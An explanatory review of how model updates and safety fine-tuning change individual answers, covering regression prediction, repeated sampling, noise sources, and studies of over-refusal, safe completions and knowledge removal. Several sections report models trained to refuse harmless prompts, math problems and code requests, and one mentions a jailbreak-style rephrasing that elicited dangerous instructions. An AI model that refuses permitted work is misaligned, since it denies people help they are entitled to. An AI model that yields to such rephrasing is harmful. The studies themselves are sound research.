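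Cho and colleagues mainly aimed to prevent losses by mixing practice questions from other tasks into the training data. In one comparison, accuracy on unrelated tasks that the practice questions didn't cover fell by 4.3 points without them and rose by 1.1 points with them. The model learned the new task about equally well in both cases. When practice questions replaced some of the medical questions instead of adding to them, they still reduced the worst loss, but the improvement in medicine shrank from 1.17 to 0.49 points.

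### Predicting which answers will be lost

If developers could predict losses, they could send the questions at risk to a person or back to the older model. Sheng and Lu looked for warning signs of losses in six pairs of open models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. They treated one pair, Llama 2 and Llama 3, separately because the newer model was so much stronger. The tests were two multiple-choice benchmarks, two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of programming tasks.

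Losses were common in all of these comparisons. On MMLU-Pro, the five main pairs had loss rates of 25% to 29%, even though their net changes ranged from −0.6 to +14.2 points. The most extreme case was the update from Mistral 0.2 to 0.3. Accuracy on the MATH benchmark rose by 1.8 points, but the newer model failed 248 of the 449 problems the older one had solved.

The details of a test can even change whether accuracy rises or falls. Sheng and Lu found that accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell slightly between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, whereas *Beyond the Mean* found a rise of 1.6 points on its 2,000 questions. Sheng and Lu had the models choose an option without writing out any reasoning first, so their scores may differ from those under other conditions.

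They tested two kinds of warning sign. Some use one model's output, such as its confidence in its answer. Others compare the two versions, for example by measuring how much less likely the new model is to write the old model's answer. To score each sign, they took the questions the old model got right and calculated the chance that a randomly chosen loss would look riskier than a randomly chosen retained answer. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

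The new model's confidence worked well on MMLU-Pro, where it scored between 0.82 and 0.85, but was less useful on MATH, where it scored between 0.57 and 0.68. On MATH, adding a comparison of the two versions helped for three of the five main pairs. The comparison helped most often on programming tasks, but one programming benchmark had only 10 to 17 losses per pair, too few to rank the methods reliably. No sign worked best everywhere, and combining several was rarely better than using the best one.

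These scores also depend on knowing that the old model was right, which a developer usually won't know when a user asks a new question. Without that information, the score for confidence on MMLU-Pro fell to between 0.59 and 0.63. A model may have low confidence on a question because it can no longer answer it correctly, or because neither version ever could.

Sheng and Lu then simulated sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model. For one Qwen update, choosing questions by the new model's confidence recovered 40% of the losses on school mathematics problems, four times as many as choosing at random. But using the old model also gives up some of the new model's gains. Sheng and Lu give three examples of choosing questions by comparing the two versions, and overall accuracy clearly improved in only one, by 1.8 points on a benchmark of 164 programming tasks, or about three tasks.

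The confidence results also suggest that many losses reflect close decisions rather than lost knowledge. On multiple-choice questions, losses were concentrated where the old model had low confidence. Dutta and colleagues similarly found that compression mostly changes answers with a small gap between the first and second choices. The link between low confidence and losses was weaker in mathematics and programming, where one mistake can make a long answer wrong.

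Guessing could account for every loss on GPQA, the harder of the two multiple-choice benchmarks, although some losses may still be real. Each question has four options, and the older models in the main pairs scored only 28–33%, so most of their right answers could have been lucky guesses. If knowledge stayed the same and every guess were independent, 51–64% of the older models' right answers would become wrong. The observed loss rates were lower, at 29–47%.

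Sheng and Lu had each model always choose its most likely output, so running the same version again should give the same answers. But a repeatable loss isn't necessarily meaningful. If a model's first choice has a probability of 41% and its second 40%, almost any further training could reverse them, and a single run would record that change the same way as the loss of an answer the model had given with near certainty. As Sheng and Lu acknowledge, *Beyond the Mean* argues for a more reliable method, the Reliable Change Index, which compares each change with the measurement error but requires many answers to every question.

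## Asking each question many times to separate real change from noise

A language model can give different answers to the same question, each with some probability, and a single run shows only one of them. The probability that an answer is right is the model's success rate on that question. A developer can estimate it by asking the question many times in separate conversations and calculating the fraction of answers that are right. A setting called temperature controls how much the answers vary. At zero, the model always picks the most probable next fragment of text, and at higher settings it picks less probable ones more often.

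The estimate is noisy too. If the true success rate is *p* and the model answers *K* times, the standard error of the observed rate is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{K}}$$

If a model's true rate of right answers to a question is 50%, the rate measured from ten answers has a standard error of 16 percentage points, so anything from three to seven right answers would be unremarkable. At a true rate of 99%, the standard error is only 3 points. Teachers can't reduce the noise by repeating a question, because students remember their earlier attempts.

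Repeated answers also make the average more precise. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates two sources of noise, the variation in a model's answers to the same question and the choice of questions. Averaging more answers per question reduces only the first, which was usually the larger in question-by-question comparisons of many pairs of models. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, two typical models that answer each problem once have to differ by about 8 points before the gap is statistically significant. Averaging many answers per problem lowers that threshold to between 2 and 4 points.

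### The Reliable Change Index

Clinical psychologists have long needed to tell whether one patient has changed, since a therapy can raise a group's average while some of its members get worse. Jacobson and Truax (1991), in *Clinical Significance*, proposed dividing each client's change in score by the standard error of the difference between two scores:

$$RC = \frac{x_2 - x_1}{S_\text{diff}}, \qquad S_\text{diff} = \sqrt{2}\; s\sqrt{1-r}$$

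Here *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the client's scores before and after therapy, *s* is the standard deviation of scores in a comparison group, and *r* is the test's reliability, the correlation between scores when the same people take it twice. The typical error in one score is *s*√(1 − *r*), and the √2 accounts for the error in both scores. Measurement error alone would push the index outside ±1.96 only about 5% of the time, so they treat any value outside that range as reliable change.

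In their worked example, a client's score rises from 32.5 to 47.5 on a test with a standard deviation of 7.5 and a reliability of 0.80. The standard error of the difference is 4.74, which gives an index of 3.16. On this test, any change of more than 9.3 points counts as reliable.

A smaller change doesn't prove that the client stayed the same. Blampied (2022), in *Reliable change and the reliable change index*, calls such cases "indeterminate" and warns that the size of the error depends on the group of people tested. McAleavey (2021), in *When (Not) to Rely on the Reliable Change Index*, argues that researchers often miscalculate the index and that it misses many real changes.

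### The index applied to 2,000 questions

In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli applied the index to language models, using benchmark questions in place of clients. The study compared Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 with Qwen 3, all small open models, on 500 MMLU-Pro questions each in physics, law, psychology and economics. Each model answered every question ten times at a temperature of 0.7, for a total of 80,000 answers.

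To estimate reliability, Cacioli repeatedly split each question's ten answers into two sets of five and measured how closely the two sets agreed across all 2,000 questions. Reliability was at least 0.966 for every model. The smallest reliable change was 0.167 for the Llama pair and 0.107 for the Qwen pair. Success rates over ten answers move in steps of 0.1, so a question in either pair had to gain or lose at least two right answers to count as reliably changed.

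Many questions never varied. In both models of a pair, the ten answers were either all right or all wrong on 1,048 questions for Llama and 1,348 for Qwen. Cacioli reports the results with and without those questions:

| | Llama 3 to 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 37.0% to 38.6% | 44.9% to 47.7% |
| **All 2,000 questions** | | |
| Improved | 11.0% | 15.3% |
| No reliable change | 78.7% | 72.0% |
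| Deteriorated | 10.3% | 12.7% |
| **After exclusions** | 952 questions | 652 questions |
| Improved | 33.7% | 46.9% |
| No reliable change | 37.9% | 14.1% |
| Deteriorated | 28.4% | 39.0% |

The Llama figures contradict each other. The percentages for the whole benchmark correspond to 426 changed questions, but those after exclusions correspond to 591, and excluding questions can't increase the number that changed. The smaller number would fit a cut-off of three answers out of ten instead of two. If the cut-off of 0.167 is right, about 16% of all questions improved, 13.5% got worse and 70.5% showed no reliable change. The Qwen figures are consistent.

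Llama 3.1 improved in economics, law and psychology but got worse in physics, where about two questions improved for every three that deteriorated. Qwen 3 improved in economics, physics and psychology but got worse in law, where four questions improved for every five that deteriorated. Differences this large between subjects would be very unlikely to arise by chance. Someone who switched to Llama 3.1 for physics because its average had risen would have got a worse model for that subject.

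For the Llama pair, Cacioli also compared the index with the usual method of running each version once at a temperature of zero. The single runs flagged 329 questions as changed, and the index classed 83 of those as not reliably changed. In the other direction, the single runs missed 179 of the 425 questions that the index classed as changed, or 42%. (The paper describes the 83 as a quarter of the unchanged questions. They are a quarter of the flagged ones, and only about 5% of the questions that the index left unchanged.)

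Some of those misses aren't really mistakes. If a success rate falls from 90% to 60%, the right answer may still be the most probable one. In that case, a user who always runs the model at temperature zero would never notice the drop. Other misses may be false alarms from the index.

### False alarms on questions of medium difficulty

The index uses a single standard error for every question in a pair. That may be a fair approximation for clients taking a long questionnaire, but it can't be for repeated right-or-wrong answers, because their noise depends on the success rate. For Llama 3, 1,430 of the 2,000 questions gave the same result all ten times. These questions lower the pooled standard error, which the index then applies to questions whose answers vary a lot.

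For a question that stays at 50%, the true standard error of the difference between two sets of ten answers is 0.22, while the pooled figure for Llama is 0.085. The next table gives the binomial probability that two sets of ten answers differ by two or more when nothing has changed.

| True success rate, same both times | Chance that the index reports a change |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 20% or 80% | 39% |
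| 10% or 90% | 24% |
| 1% or 99% | 0.8% |

The method is supposed to be wrong about 5% of the time. At a success rate of 50%, that would require a cut-off of five answers out of ten.

Cacioli acknowledges that the noise varies with difficulty but argues that the pooled estimate is, if anything, conservative, because estimating the noise separately by difficulty flags even more changes as reliable. This doesn't follow, because a conservative method is one that raises few false alarms, and finding more changes with another method doesn't show that the pooled estimate raises few.

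The paper also runs a permutation check, randomly swapping the version labels 1,000 times and counting how many questions appear to improve or deteriorate each time. For Llama, the 95th percentile of these chance counts was 229, and both the 321 observed improvements and the 270 observed deteriorations exceeded it. For Qwen, the 95th percentile was 299. The 306 improvements exceeded it but the 254 deteriorations did not, and Cacioli concludes that chance could have produced that many deteriorations.

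The check seems to have tested whether improvements outnumber deteriorations by more than luck would allow, not whether either exceeds the noise. If all ten answers to a question swap versions together, a fall from nine right to three becomes a rise from three to nine. The question still counts as changed, and only the direction is random. With 560 changed questions, as in the Qwen pair, coin tosses would put more than about 299 on a given side only 5% of the time, which matches the reported cut-off exactly.

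It also explains how both Llama counts could pass the test. Coin tosses would give a cut-off of 229 for 426 changed questions, but the counts come from the 591. The cut-off for those is about 315, which the improvements barely exceed and the deteriorations don't reach. Testing for noise would require shuffling the twenty individual answers to each question between the two versions.

Most of the changes of four or more answers out of ten must still be real, including many of the Qwen deteriorations that seemed to fail the permutation check. About 300 of the Llama questions changed by that much. Chance would produce only about 110 such changes even if all 952 questions left after the exclusions had a true success rate of 50%, which is the noisiest case. For Qwen, about 470 questions changed by that much, and chance would produce at most 75. The study can't separate changes of two or three answers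 from noise.

Cacioli recommends at least three answers per question, because reliability would then reach 0.90. Three answers are enough to tell easy questions from hard ones, which is what reliability measures here, but far too few to show whether performance on a single question changed. A model with a 50% chance of answering a question correctly will get all three answers right or all three wrong a quarter of the time. Similarly, when the Montreal students were retested, their totals were stable even though their individual answers changed.

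### How many answers one question needs

A binomial model lets the noise depend on the question. It assumes that each answer is right with probability *p* before training and *q* afterwards, independently of the others. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% threshold, each version needs about

$$n = 7.85 \times \frac{p(1-p) + q(1-q)}{(p-q)^2}$$

answers, where 7.85 is the square of 1.96 + 0.84, the values for the threshold and the chance of detection. For a fall from 80% to 60%, that is 7.85 × 0.40 / 0.04, or about 80 answers from each version. With ten, the chance of detecting the fall is only about one in six, so "indeterminate" is the right word for most questions that fail the test. A fall from 80% to 70% takes about 290.

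Measuring changes in rare behaviours takes many more replies. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* estimates that telling a misalignment rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies per model. Replies to different wordings of the same question aren't fully independent. In that paper they tended to agree, which made the variance of a comparison as much as three times larger.

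Collecting 80 answers to each of 2,000 questions from each of two versions would produce 320,000 answers. Testing that many questions at the 5% threshold would also produce up to 100 false alarms. A stricter threshold of 0.1% would reduce that to about 2, but would require about 170 answers per question from each version instead of 80.

A plan that needs fewer answers is to ask every question ten times, then ask the ones with suspicious results 80 more times. With 400 such questions, the total would be 104,000 answers. The final comparison should use only the new answers from both versions, because some of the first results will look worse than they are by chance and will regress to the mean when the questions are asked again.

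Bayesian methods give a range of plausible success rates instead of a yes-or-no result. The beta-binomial model, a common choice for a single question, starts by treating every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, then updates that with the results. After eight right answers out of ten, the 95% range runs from 48% to 94%. After 64 out of 80, it runs from about 70% to 87%. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) recommends a similar method, collecting answers until the ranges are narrow enough and reporting a difference only when two ranges don't overlap. That rule is cautious, since ranges can overlap a little even when the difference is statistically significant.

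Hierarchical models also use results on other questions to estimate the success rate on each one. If nearly all the questions in a subject have success rates close to 0 or 100%, then ten right answers out of ten probably mean that the AI model's true success rate on that question is close to 100%. If most are near 70%, the same result is more likely to include some luck, so the hierarchical model gives a lower estimate. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, analysed results on GAIA, a set of tasks for AI agents, on which success rates cluster in two groups. A beta-binomial model, which allows the rates to vary, fitted better than a plain binomial one.

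*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) uses a hierarchical model to decide when to stop repeating a question. The method drops a question once its success rate is known precisely enough, but stops less readily when a model almost always fails, since a rare success can matter a lot in a test of dangerous abilities. In nine trials with about 200 questions and ten planned answers per question, it removed between 57% and 97% of the answers and changed the average score by 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. Those savings apply to estimating an average, and finding out which questions changed takes more answers. The hierarchical model can also hide a real loss on a few unusual questions, because it pulls their estimates towards those of the group.

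### Flips from hardware, prompts and random seeds

Setting the temperature to zero doesn't guarantee the same answer every time. Servers process several users' requests in batches, and *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a different batch size can change the order in which the chip adds up numbers. The chip rounds as it goes, so a different order can give a slightly different total. If the two most probable next fragments of text are nearly tied, that can change which one the model writes, and everything after it may be different. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a test in which Qwen3-8B answered the same prompt alone and in larger batches. In a batch of eight, its output changed from the 58th fragment onwards, while the three other batches gave the original text.

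In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026) measured several such sources separately. They used two models, with 9 and 27 billion weights, that pick one option from a fixed list, and counted how many of 2,400 decisions changed. The table includes two programs for running models, vLLM and llama.cpp.

| What changed | Flips, 9B model | Flips, 27B model |
|---|---|---|
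| Restart of llama.cpp | 0 | 0 |
| Restart of vLLM, full precision | 0 | 4 |
| Restart of vLLM, 8-bit model | 5 | 0 |
| Restart of vLLM, 4-bit model | 20 | 22 |
| Different program | 6–8 | 13–16 |
| Batch size of 8 instead of 1 | 8 | 15 |
| Different low-level arithmetic routine | 10 | 14 |
| Compression to 8 bits | 21–51 | 25–39 |
| Compression to 4 bits | 139 | 84–136 |

Everything except compression changed less than 1% of decisions. The effect of 4-bit compression stood out clearly from this noise, but one 8-bit version changed hardly more decisions than restarting the 4-bit model did. No single allowance for noise would have worked, because the number of changed decisions depended on the model, the format and the program.

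These figures probably understate the noise for models that write out long answers, because an early difference can affect the rest of the answer. Blagojevich and Sunderland cite work by Yuan and collaborators in which changing the type and number of processors or the batch size moved accuracy by up to 9%. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes a way to get identical results on different processors with less slowdown than an earlier fix. By contrast, *Sirius-Tiamat* (Khan and Tiwari, 2026) reran a small model at full precision with different batch sizes and row orders and found no changes in 2,294 decisions.

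Changing how a question is presented can change more answers than repeating it exactly. In *Labels, Sources and Routes*, Satla and Nagaraj (2026) gave GPT-4o 50 reasoning questions, then asked them again with only the labels on the answer options changed. The model got 39 right both times, but five right answers became wrong and five wrong ones became right. The new labels changed eleven answers in all, while an exact repeat changed four. Satla and Nagaraj picked this case afterwards as an illustration, so it isn't typical of every model. Across 18 model versions with the temperature set to zero, the share of answers that changed was 6.7 percentage points higher with new labels than with an exact repeat, and 8.2 points higher with a new order. In another group of 13 versions, tested at their default temperature, both differences were below one point.

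Fine-tuning the same model on the same data can give different results depending on the random seed, which affects details such as the order of the examples. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned small models on harmless data five times, changing only the seed, and measured how many of 440 unsafe requests each model fulfilled. In the most extreme case, the same training setup produced one model that fulfilled 73% and another that fulfilled 82%. Scores also varied when they tested the same model five times.

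### Running the old model against itself

Most of these sources of noise affect an evaluation with or without training, so the natural control is to test the earlier checkpoint twice. Noise mostly cancels in an average but not in a count of losses, so the count needs to be compared with the count from that control.

In the invented example from earlier, the model lost 90 of its right answers after safety fine-tuning. Suppose the developer runs the earlier checkpoint twice and finds 60 losses and 60 gains between the two runs. Then about 60 losses are normal for this model and benchmark, and the 30 extra losses are the first sign of real damage.

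But subtracting one count from the other doesn't reliably measure that damage, because training can also change the amount of noise. If a question's success rate goes from *p* to *q*, the chance of a loss is *p*(1 − *q*), compared with *p*(1 − *p*) when the earlier checkpoint runs twice. Suppose the 60 losses came from 240 questions that the earlier checkpoint answered correctly half the time. If training raises the success rate to 100% on 200 of them and leaves the other 40 unchanged, the 240 questions now produce only about 10 losses. The new model could then fail 40 other questions that the earlier checkpoint always answered correctly and still show only about 50 losses, fewer than the 60 from running the earlier checkpoint twice.

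Running each checkpoint twice largely separates real losses from noise. The developer pairs the first old run with the first new run, and the second with the second, then counts the questions that went from right to wrong in both pairs. The 40 forgotten facts would all be counted. A question that stays at 50% is counted only if it is right in both old runs and wrong in both new ones, which happens one time in 16, so the 40 uncertain questions would add only two or three.

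At a temperature of zero, with the same program and the same batches, the earlier checkpoint may reproduce every answer when rerun and show no noise, even on questions where its decision is nearly tied. It is better to run both checkpoints at the temperature users will have, restart the server between runs, and include some runs with the answer options in a different order. A single repeat can also mislead. When Blagojevich and Sunderland started one 4-bit model three times, comparing the runs in pairs gave 4, 22 and 22 flips.

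Asking each question many times can show that a particular checkpoint has lost answers, but not that the training method would cause the same losses again, because another random seed might produce a different set. A developer who wants to draw conclusions about the method also has to repeat the training with other seeds.

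## Experiments on safety training: refusals and losses near sensitive subjects

Safety fine-tuning differs from most other training because it teaches a model when not to answer. A model that applies this lesson too widely refuses harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones, which is called over-refusal. A standard example is refusing to explain how to kill a Python process, where "kill" just means stopping a program. XSTest, a widely used benchmark, has 250 harmless prompts of this kind and 200 harmful ones for comparison.

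### How refusals spread to harmless requests

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, illustrate the mechanism with a training example that pairs a refusal with a request for help making a fake testimonial video, in which actors pose as real customers. Only the deception is harmful, but training makes refusal more likely given the whole prompt, including "Can you help me" and "create a video". The model may then associate those phrases with refusing and turn down someone who wants to make an honest video. Xue and colleagues call such harmless cues refusal triggers.

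To test the idea, Xue and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite harmful training prompts to remove only the harmful part. A prompt about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening the cabinet legally and securely. GPT-4o also wrote three paraphrases of each harmless version, each less similar to the original than the last. Xue and colleagues then fine-tuned a version of Llama 3 8B that lacked its usual refusals. One run used only harmful prompts, and another added ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. The table shows how often the model refused the harmless prompts.

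| Harmless prompt | Before training | Trained on harmful prompts only | Trained on both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten training prompt | 3.6% | 100% | 71.4% |
| Closest paraphrase | 3.2% | 100% | 70.6% |
| Middle paraphrase | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64.3% |
| Most distant paraphrase | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

In the mixed run, the model refused less often as prompts moved away from the training data, but it still refused almost half of the most distant ones. For the filing cabinet, the most distant prompt was a question about safely obtaining documents from an office.

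Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, explain the spread in terms of the model's weights. Training on a prompt *x* changes the weights so that a response *y* becomes more likely. The same change affects the probability of *y* for any other prompt *x*′, roughly in proportion to a measure of similarity, *K*:

$$\Delta P(y \mid x') \propto K(x', x)$$

*K* is high when adjusting the same weights changes the output for both prompts. If *x* is harmful and *y* is a refusal, refusals become more likely for every prompt that has a high *K* with *x*, harmful or not. Lu and colleagues measured *K* on small sets of prompts and found that it stayed high between harmful prompts and their harmless look-alikes throughout training.

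Lu and colleagues fine-tuned three models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful prompts with refusals. Refusals of harmful prompts rose together with refusals of harmless prompts that resembled them. The two larger models responded safely to more than 90% of the harmful prompts but also refused more than 20% of the harmless look-alikes. In the smallest model, the probability of refusing an ordinary prompt reached about 10% during training, a change that a single run at temperature zero would probably miss.

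Adding look-alikes (harmless requests that resemble harmful ones) with proper answers to the training data reduces over-refusal but doesn't eliminate it. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) offers a reason. In Llama 2 7B, different harmful examples push the weights in similar directions, so their effects add up more than those of look-alikes, which push in more varied directions. The combined effect of the harmful examples also favours refusing a look-alike over answering it, and can outweigh the effect of training on that look-alike with its correct answer.

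If these accounts are right, losses should be most common near the harmful training prompts. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports results that fit this prediction, from training on jailbreaks, which are harmful requests worded to get past a model's refusals. In a model with 8 billion weights, refusals of harmless prompts in the same style rose from 20–22% to 74–84%. Refusals of plainly worded harmless prompts rose less, from 4.5% to 32–36%. A smaller model showed the same pattern, with larger increases.

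Safety training can also cause refusals on tasks far from any sensitive subject. Xue and colleagues tested their Llama model on unrelated tasks after training it on harmful prompts and about 22,000 Alpaca examples. It refused 95.8% of school math problems and 99.1% of requests for database code, compared with 0% and 0.8% before the training. In another test, it refused only 57.2% of general user questions. Similarity to harmful prompts can't explain why it refused math and code more often than general questions, so the model had probably learned to refuse very broadly.

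Replacing the Alpaca examples with 248 harmless prompts made from refusal triggers cut refusals of mathematics problems to 1.0%. On the hard part of OR-Bench, a large set of harmless prompts that look harmful, the model still refused 59.2%, compared with 16.8% before any safety training. According to the paper's text, refusals fell below their starting level, but in its table they are above that level on all five benchmarks for this model. The new examples also made the model somewhat less safe, as it complied with 8.0% of harmful requests on one benchmark, up from 1.4% with Alpaca.

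### Training a model to refuse political persuasion

López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, tried to teach a model to refuse only part of a subject. A civics tutor, for example, might need to answer factual questions about an election but refuse to write manipulative propaganda about it. They generated about 40,000 prompts asking for political manipulation or targeted persuasion, then instructed Qwen3-8B to refuse them and collected its refusals as training data.

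A separate model, WildGuard, checked that each response really was a refusal. With one attempt per prompt, 19.88% of the prompts produced no usable refusal. López-Ávila and colleagues thought that these might be the hardest examples, so instead of dropping them they tried again with stronger instructions, which left only 0.20% without one. They then fine-tuned the model on the refusals. The results after four passes through the data were:

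| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals of political persuasion requests | 9.47% | 84.75% |
| Unsafe responses, average of three broader tests | 26.26% | 0.14% |
| Refusals of harmless XSTest prompts | 2.00% | 74.00% |

The harmful training prompts were all political, but the model also became much safer on general tests of harmful requests. López-Ávila and colleagues warn that this gain can't be separated from the rise in over-refusal. A model that refuses almost anything suspicious will do well on any test that contains only harmful prompts.

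The model answered 245 of the 250 harmless XSTest prompts before training and 65 afterwards. These totals show that between 180 and 185 prompts went from an answer to a refusal.

In separate runs, López-Ávila and colleagues looked for training data that would reduce over-refusal. One experiment used pairs of prompts on the same subject, one harmless and one harmful. In one pair, the harmless prompt is a question about the Australian Border Force's role in a refugee policy, and the harmful one is a request for a text condemning the force's enforcement of that policy as malicious. The researchers added about 5,000 of the harmless prompts, with the model's normal answers, to the refusal data.

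On 1,539 new pairs, this cut refusals of the harmless prompts from 32.94% to 4.16% (443 fewer) and refusals of the harmful prompts from 91.88% to 87.72% (64 fewer). Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm the answers to harmful prompts could do. It seems easy to accept for partisan essays and much harder to accept for instructions that could get someone killed.

The benefit was also limited to prompts similar to those added. In another comparison, adding a checked version of the harmless prompts reduced refusals on new harmless political prompts from 53.0% to 4.6%, but refusals on XSTest stayed at 13.2%. The same addition to a DeepSeek model cut refusals on the new prompts from 82.0% to 28.7%, while its XSTest refusals rose slightly, from 18.0% to 19.2%. Testing only political questions would therefore overstate the overall improvement.

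XSTest refusals fell when López-Ávila and colleagues replaced harmless answers written by another model with the target model's own checked answers, from 15.2% to 5.2% in one comparison and from 25.2% to 4.4% in another. In the runs they repeated, changing the random seed moved XSTest refusals by up to 8 points. The first drop, of 10 points, is only slightly larger than that, but the jump from 2% to 74% is far larger.

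Safety training doesn't always cause such severe over-refusal. López-Ávila and colleagues quote published results for ThinkSafe, a similar method that trains the same model on many kinds of harmful prompts. The resulting model refused only 1.2% of the harmless XSTest prompts and gave unsafe responses an average of 5.6% of the time on the three broader tests.

### The same training in different models

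In *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025) applied DPO to two sizes of Llama 3.1 and two of Qwen 2.5. For each model, they collected unsafe answers it had given to jailbreaks and paired them with safe ones. Most of the safety improvement generally came from the first 2,000 examples.

Over-refusal was much less predictable. Refusal rates on OR-Bench stayed fairly stable in three of the models, but Llama 3.1 70B refused more than 20% of the prompts after training on nearly 4,000 examples. With 50,000 examples, Llama 3.1 8B refused up to 35% of the full benchmark and 70% of its hard part. Qwen 2.5 72B's refusal rate remained stable even after 100,000 examples. Results from one model are therefore a poor guide to how the same training set will affect another.

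Results also differed across the general ability tests. After the main training, all four models kept their scores on a collection of mostly multiple-choice benchmarks, but Llama 3.1 70B did much worse on a version of MMLU that required written answers. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues think over-refusal may explain the drop. They scored each written answer by how many word sequences it shared with the right answer, so a change in style could also have lowered the score.

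Multiple-choice tests can miss refusals completely. Lu and colleagues, for example, calculated MMLU accuracy by comparing the probabilities that a model gave to the letters A, B, C and D, so the model had no chance to refuse. It could refuse every question about viruses in conversation and still get full marks for virology. A stable MMLU score is therefore very weak evidence that safety training has left a model as useful as before.

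Even benchmarks designed to measure over-refusal give very different results for the same model. After standard safety fine-tuning by Lu and colleagues, Qwen 2.5 7B refused 13% of the harmless prompts on two benchmarks, 20% on a third, 34% on XSTest and 66% on OR-Bench.

Lu and colleagues reduced these refusals by first training the model to represent harmful prompts and harmless look-alikes differently. Refusals on OR-Bench fell from 66% to 29%, and the share of safe responses to harmful prompts barely changed, from 95% to 94%. In Llama 3 8B, however, accuracy fell by 5 and 6 points on two tests that mostly cover school science, and by 2 points on MMLU.

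Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open models and found almost no correlation (−0.03) between how often they refused harmless prompts and how often they complied harmfully with toxic ones. With so few models, a moderate correlation in either direction remains possible. But some models clearly did better than others on both measures. On OR-Bench, Qwen 2.5 7B refused 0.8% of harmless prompts and gave unsafe answers to 0.2% of toxic ones, while Airavata, an Indian model, refused 40.7% and gave unsafe answers to 11.7%. Greater safety may bring more over-refusal within a single training run, but a developer with better data or methods can improve both.

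### Losses in reasoning

Some losses have little to do with sensitive subjects. Wang and colleagues describe research by Lin and collaborators in which reinforcement learning from human feedback reduced performance in translation, reading comprehension and general question answering.

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, studied models that had already been trained to reason through problems. That training had made the models less safe. Safety fine-tuning restored their safety but lowered their accuracy on all three reasoning benchmarks. Huang and colleagues compared DirectRefusal, a training set of short, standard refusals, with SafeChain, a set of long responses with worked-out reasoning from a stronger model. DirectRefusal made the models safer than SafeChain did, but it also reduced their reasoning accuracy more.

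The damage can't be due only to short refusals teaching a model to think less. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites work by Zhang and collaborators in which safety training with shorter reasoning gave a better balance between safety and ability. Huang and colleagues suggest that training responses may do less damage when they resemble what the model would write itself. This would fit the lower over-refusal that López-Ávila and colleagues got from a model's own answers. However, in the case that prompted the suggestion, the safety gain was also smaller.

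### Partial answers instead of refusals

Training a model to either answer or refuse makes its behaviour depend heavily on wording. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) give an example in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. OpenAI's earlier model o3 gave detailed instructions for igniting fireworks material from a distance when the request was phrased as a technical problem, but refused a more direct request for the same information. The problem is common in dual-use subjects such as biology and cybersecurity, where the same facts can help a student or an attacker.

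OpenAI's alternative, safe-completion training, judges the response instead of the apparent intent of the request. During reinforcement learning, one score, *s*, measures how safe the response is and another, *h*, measures how helpful it is. Both run from 0 to 1, and the reward is their product:

$$r = h \times s$$

A detailed set of dangerous instructions has *s* = 0, so its reward is 0 however helpful it is. A bare refusal might have *s* = 1 and *h* = 0.1, for a reward of 0.1. An overview that explains the science but leaves out the dangerous steps might have *s* = 1 and *h* = 0.6, for a reward of 0.6. Suggesting a safe alternative also counts as helpful.

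Yuan and colleagues trained otherwise matched models with either refusals or safe completions, then compared them on about 9,000 ChatGPT prompts. Safe-completion training made responses to dual-use prompts safer and slightly more helpful. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, the two models were about equally safe, but the safe-completion model scored about half a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. Human reviewers judged a separate sample about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses safe, compared with 87% for the refusal model. They found the safe-completion model more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal model more helpful 30% of the time.

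The improvement did not extend to openly malicious requests about illicit activities, where the safe-completion model was slightly less safe. Yuan and colleagues argue that its extra failures were probably less serious. Their helpfulness averages cover only responses graded safe, so each model's average may reflect a somewhat different mix of prompts.

Partial answers make losses harder to count. If a model used to explain a laboratory procedure in full and now gives only an overview, the overview may be enough for a biology teacher but leave out the part a researcher needs. A right-or-wrong score can't show this difference, so an evaluation needs to record how much of the original answer remains.

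### Removing hazardous knowledge

Other methods try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, so that it has nothing to refuse. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li et al., 2024) introduced a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. It also used a method called CUT to try to remove the biology and cybersecurity knowledge from Zephyr-7B, a small open model. The table gives accuracy in percent.

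| Test | Before | After | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 65.5 | 29.3 | −36.2 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 42.9 | 24.9 | −18.0 |
| WMDP chemistry | 44.2 | 40.5 | −3.7 |
| MMLU virology | 52.4 | 22.9 | −29.5 |
| MMLU computer security | 63.0 | 50.0 | −13.0 |
| MMLU college computer science | 50.0 | 47.0 | −3.0 |
| MMLU college biology | 65.3 | 64.6 | −0.7 |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.5 | 57.0 | −1.5 |

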